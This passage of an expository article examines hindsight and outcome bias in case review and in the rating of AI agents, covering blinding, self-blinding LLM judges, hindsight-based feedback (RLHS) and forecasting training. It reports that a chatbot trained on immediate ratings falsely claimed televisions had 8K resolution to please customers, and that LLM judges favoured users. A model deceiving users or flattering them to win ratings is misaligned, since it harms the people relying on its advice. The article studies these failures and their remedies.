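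The junior behaved properly in these comparisons, so the comparisons don't show whether the prompt would also lead supervisors to excuse careless work. Excusing careless work would be a problem in error annotations, which have to identify real faults. An annotator could do something similar for an AI agent by writing down what the agent had seen before each choice. Brown and Millar's prompt may have worked through empathy, however, and writing this record needs no sympathy for the agent, so the result from auditors may not carry over.

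### Considering how else the case could have ended

Roese and Vohs favour a technique called "consider the opposite", in which reviewers explain how a different result could have happened. Knowing an outcome brings to mind the facts that fit it, and people tend to stop at the first explanation that seems adequate. Explaining another result makes them search the facts again.

In a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, which Roese and Vohs describe, clinicians considered several possible diagnoses for a patient, such as alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true, which reduced their hindsight bias but didn't remove it.

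Asking for too many alternatives can make the bias worse. In *When debiasing backfires*, participants listed either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while listing ten increased it. Ten thoughts were hard to produce, and participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely to have ended any other way.

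*Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation with experiments on a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve alternatives increased the bias, except when participants attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three. A review form that asks for ten would probably do more harm than good.

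It is less clear that considering the opposite changes verdicts on professionals. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, tested two remedies on 157 American state judges. With one, judges who knew about a bad outcome rated the auditor about as favourably as judges who knew no outcome. Roese and Vohs count this study as evidence for considering the opposite. But *Strategi mitigasi bias hindsight evaluator dalam keputusan auditor independen* (2010), an Indonesian paper on the same problem, links the study to a different technique, directing the evaluator's attention to other stakeholders. These might include employees who would lose their jobs if an auditor wrongly warned that a company was about to fail.

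*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because researchers may choose to test remedies where they expect a strong bias, but it still suggests that the successes may not generalise.

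Even a remedy that fully corrected a reviewer's estimate of the odds could leave outcome bias in place.

### Structured review

In a structured review, the reviewer works through a case in a fixed order, usually answering separate questions about each stage. Vollam and colleagues used this method for deaths after intensive care and reached high agreement, but all their reviewers knew who had died. Van Sassen and colleagues gave supervisors a form with separate prompts for praise and criticism, and the outcome still changed the scores and the amount of criticism. A form can therefore make reviews more consistent without removing the outcome's influence.

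A dated timeline may be a more useful kind of structure. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel and colleagues (2009) in which people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded. After learning the outcome, they tried to recreate their estimates. They remembered the pattern well but placed each rise in confidence earlier than it had happened. A case reviewer might similarly believe that a patient's condition was obvious on Monday when the key result arrived on Wednesday. A list of when each result arrived would correct that mistake.

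The format in which reviewers see the events also matters. In another experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, showing a road accident as a computer animation more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. These experiments measured judgments of likelihood, so applying their results to case review is an inference.

### Blinding and its obstacles

Blind review removes the need to correct for the outcome, because the outcome can't affect the verdict if the reviewer neither knows nor guesses how the case ended. In practice, it is hard to keep reviewers from knowing or guessing.

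The person who removes the outcome from the file usually knows it. If they write a summary, they may select the facts that seem important given the outcome. Cutting the original record off at the time of the decision leaves less room for this. But a strict cutoff can also remove information the reviewer needs, which is why Vollam and colleagues argued against hiding the likely outcome. For example, a second reading of the original X-ray happens after the decision but may show what was visible on the film at the time. A blind reviewer could see the film without the later report.

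Reviewers may also suspect a bad outcome just because a case is under review, as the American emergency physicians who were not told the outcome may have done. A hospital can make the outcome harder to guess by including cases in which the patient recovered and telling reviewers that it has.

An AI agent's trajectory poses a further problem because each step has its own information cutoff. An annotator who reads the whole run before marking step 4 already knows what happened at step 15. Annotation software could instead show one step at a time and record a mark before revealing the next. This would make some marks less accurate, since annotators sometimes realize from later steps that they misread an earlier one.

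### A blinded copy of an AI judge

Unlike a human reviewer, a language model can ask a copy of itself that never saw the biasing information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, both now old models. The biasing information was a person's race and gender, not an outcome.

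Each model made yes-or-no decisions in 65 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor wrote eight versions of each scenario, covering two genders and four races, and a ninth, "blind" version that mentioned neither gender nor race. They measured how far the answers to the other eight were from the answer to the blind version, using the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

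| Instruction or added information | Distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version, added after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from the blind ones. In several cases they made "yes" more likely in all groups. An AI judge told to ignore outcomes might similarly give successful and failed runs equal ratings that are both far from the ones it would have given blind. A test of such an instruction therefore needs a blind condition as well as a comparison of good and bad outcomes.

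Showing each model its blinded copy's answer worked much better. The models mostly adopted that answer, which brought them closer to the blind baseline than they had been without any instruction. They also no longer significantly favoured any group.

Christian and Mazor had prepared the redacted prompts for this test themselves. When the models had to decide whether to consult a copy, they did so at most 35% of the time under any instruction. When the models did the redacting, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% or 33% of its requests, depending on the instruction, and Qwen did so in 65% or 78%. An outcome would probably be harder to redact than a pronoun, because clues to it can appear in many later steps.

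Christian and Mazor also tested whether the models favoured the user in 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning. The blinded copy received the same two accounts with no indication of which was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so some bias remained. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased, though the user's side could have influenced how the models weighed the copy's answer. Simply telling GPT-4.1 not to favour the user had made it significantly biased against the user.

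A developer who wants a blind critique can avoid this remaining bias by storing the copy's answer without asking the informed model for a final verdict. That still requires an extra run of the model, and it can't help if the model learned the outcome in training.

### The case for showing raters the consequences

All these remedies assume that a reviewer would judge better without knowing the outcome. *RLHS* argues the opposite about people who rate a chatbot's advice. A rater who gives feedback straight after a conversation has to predict how the advice will work out, and the chatbot's words influence that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for making people optimistic, whether or not the advice is good.

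The paper's remedy is to simulate what happens after the conversation and show the result to the rater before asking for feedback. Its theory compares two ways of valuing advice:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here *s* is the true state of the world, such as whether a television has the feature a customer wants, and *U*(*s*) is how well the customer can expect to do in that state. The foresight value averages *U*(*s*) over *b*, the customer's beliefs after the conversation, while the hindsight value averages it over *P*, an estimate made without using anything the chatbot told the customer.

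Suppose there is a 20% chance that a television has the feature. Buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest chatbot would lead the customer to expect 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying, so the customer would buy nothing. A chatbot that falsely confirms the feature might raise the customer's estimate of that chance to 90%. The customer would then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buy the television and leave a good rating. The hindsight value of the purchase is still −0.6 on average, so feedback based on it would penalise the false claim.

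This works even if the simulation is inaccurate. If the chance under *P* were 30% instead of 20%, the hindsight value would be −0.4, which is wrong but still lower than the value of buying nothing. More importantly, the chatbot couldn't change that error by describing the television differently, so it would have no incentive to exaggerate.

The paper also proves a limit on how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first *N* periods after the conversation. If each period counts *γ* times as much as the one before, and the reward in a single period can vary by at most *R*, the remaining error in comparing two results is at most

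$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, this limit is 9 if the rater sees only the starting point, about 3.1 after 10 periods and about 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that raters correctly value what they see, apart from random error.

#### The experiments

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who were choosing among three products. The chatbot had a table of each product's features and price, but the customers couldn't see the features. Customers who bought nothing scored 0, and those who bought a product without the feature they needed scored −1. Customers who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the consequences and provided the feedback.

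A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. In one example, it told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the same training method used feedback given after customers learned whether the product met their needs, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but the average score rose to 0.18. The score was 0.12 when the small model simulated the consequences itself, which supports the claim that a rough simulation is enough. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses gave similar results.

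The researchers then had 200 people use two versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot, one trained on each kind of feedback.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

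People were equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which gave better advice. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On tests of whether a model invents facts, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the version trained with hindsight 0.50.

These results are strong evidence against relying on the immediate ratings of people who can't check the advice, but weaker evidence about blind review by experts. A reviewer with the table of features could have spotted the false claim about 8K resolution straight away, without knowing what the customer bought. The experiments didn't include such a reviewer, so they don't show whether hindsight is better than an informed blind critique. The training feedback also came from a language model, not from people with the biases that Baron and Hershey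 measured.

Hindsight also has benefits for learning what works. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, showing an AI judge the whole run produced the best-performing agents. Supervisors who read a bad ending wrote more criticism, which tends to be more specific than praise. But these benefits don't establish that a particular decision was unreasonable.

### Training on events that have resolved

Real events can replace the simulation. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast events in politics, economics and business whose outcomes they already knew. They gave the model only news published before a cutoff date, and chose events that happened after its original training data ended. A separate model used later news to determine what had happened.

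After each forecast *p*, the model in training received the reward

$$y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This reward depends entirely on the outcome, but on average a forecaster does best by giving the true probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. If it happens, a forecast of 95% scores −0.05 and a forecast of 70% scores −0.36, so the overconfident forecast looks better. But over many such events, the 95% forecast averages −0.93 and the 70% forecast averages −0.61. The outcome is a misleading guide to one forecast and a good guide to the forecaster's habits.

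Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions and tested it on later ones, including 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the Metaculus questions, the model scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 after, beating a model about seven times its size, which scored 0.211. Its average calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

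The method keeps the outcome out of the model's input and uses it only for scoring. It is harder to apply to decisions that affect the outcome. A forecast rarely changes an election, but withdrawing life support changes whether a patient lives, and nobody can then observe what would have happened with continued treatment. A reward for good forecasts also doesn't identify which steps in the model's reasoning were sound.

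### When the two positions conflict

An outcome can show whether advice served the user without showing whether the advice was reasonable. In the television example, the advice was neither helpful nor reasonable. The chatbot could already see that the set lacked 8K resolution, and the customer's disappointment reveals that its claim was false. Hindsight helps here because the rater learns something the adviser already knew.

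In Baron and Hershey's heart operation case, the patient who died was not well served in the end, but the death doesn't make the physician's decision unreasonable. The two positions therefore conflict most when a rater judges a single decision by its result, and that result depends on later chance or on facts the adviser couldn't have known.

Averaging over many results reduces the conflict, but only if the training method averages them. *RLHS* defines hindsight value as an average over possible states, but its experiments collected pairwise comparisons. These caused little trouble in the shop, where the products' features were fixed, but they could with risky decisions. In the earlier example, the bold decision was rated 75 after a success and 10 after a failure, while the cautious one was always rated 70. The bold decision won 90% of the comparisons, although the cautious one had the higher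 average rating.

Suppose the rater instead saw 20 simulated results of the bold decision and compared their average with the cautious decision's. The bold decision would win only if it failed at most once, which has a probability of about 39%, so the cautious decision would win about 61% of comparisons. Showing several possible consequences could therefore keep the main benefit of hindsight while reducing the effect of luck. This conclusion comes from a calculation, not from the *RLHS* experiments.

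The simplest way for a developer to avoid the conflict is to collect two labels, one for whether the decision was reasonable given what the decision-maker could know and one for whether it served the person affected. A sound operation that ends in death could then be correctly labeled as a reasonable decision that served the patient badly.

### A two-pass review of one case

A two-pass review could collect both labels from the same expert. In the pneumonia case, a supervisor would first read the record only up to the point where the resident prescribed antibiotics. The supervisor would then write a critique, give a grade and estimate the chance of serious harm. For example, the critique might fault the resident for not considering a blood clot, the grade might be 5 out of 10 and the estimate might be 10%. The software would then lock the critique, grade and estimate.

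Next, the supervisor learns that the patient deteriorated from a clot. The supervisor can add comments but can't change the first critique, and must mark each addition by whether the fact behind it was available at the time. The additions might look like this:

| Addition after the outcome | Availability of the fact | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's note mentioned a swollen calf | In the record | Possible criticism, subject to a blind check |
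| The resident didn't ask about recent surgery | Obtainable by asking | Possible criticism, subject to a blind check |
| A later scan showed a clot in the lung | Not available | Evidence about the result only |

The marks would not be enough to remove hindsight bias, because a fact can be available at the time and still seem important only because of the outcome. The doctors in the focus groups who learned of a homicide also pointed to passages that had been in the letter all along. A second supervisor who doesn't know the outcome should therefore read the record and judge whether the swollen calf called for a test. Asking only about the calf might reveal the outcome, so the question should appear among others about details that turned out not to matter. If the second supervisor agrees that a test was needed, the addition can become an error annotation. The first supervisor would then have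 used hindsight to find a real oversight, a benefit that a purely blind review would lose.

The reviewers also need cases that ended well, because if every case had ended badly, they would soon guess the outcome during the first pass. After a recovery, the second pass might include new praise for advice to return if symptoms got worse. The supervisor might also be tempted to excuse the missing test, but the locked critique would preserve the original criticism.

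A hospital can still review a larger share of bad outcomes than occurs naturally if the developer corrects for it. If 15% of all cases end badly but half of the reviewed cases do, the developer should count each bad case 0.3 times (15/50) and each good case 1.7 times (85/50) when calculating averages. This restores the natural mix but doesn't remove outcome bias from any individual label.

The locked grade and the checked criticisms could then be used to train a reward model for sound decisions. The result and a separate rating of how well the patient was served could be used to train a second model, which would predict consequences. Keeping the two models separate would avoid counting the result twice, the problem Yan and colleagues found when an AI judge already had the result of a software test.

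Evidence supports only parts of this procedure. The experiments with emergency physicians found that blind ratings differed from ratings made with the outcome known, and a locked first pass would preserve those differences. The focus groups come closest to testing the sequence, since their doctors stated management plans before hearing the outcome and mostly kept to them afterwards, but they had only ten participants. Christian and Mazor showed that a blinded answer can correct an AI judge's race and gender bias, but they did not show this for outcome bias. None of these studies tested the availability marks or the blind check of additions, and none compared a reward model trained on two-pass critiques with one trained on ordinary reviews.
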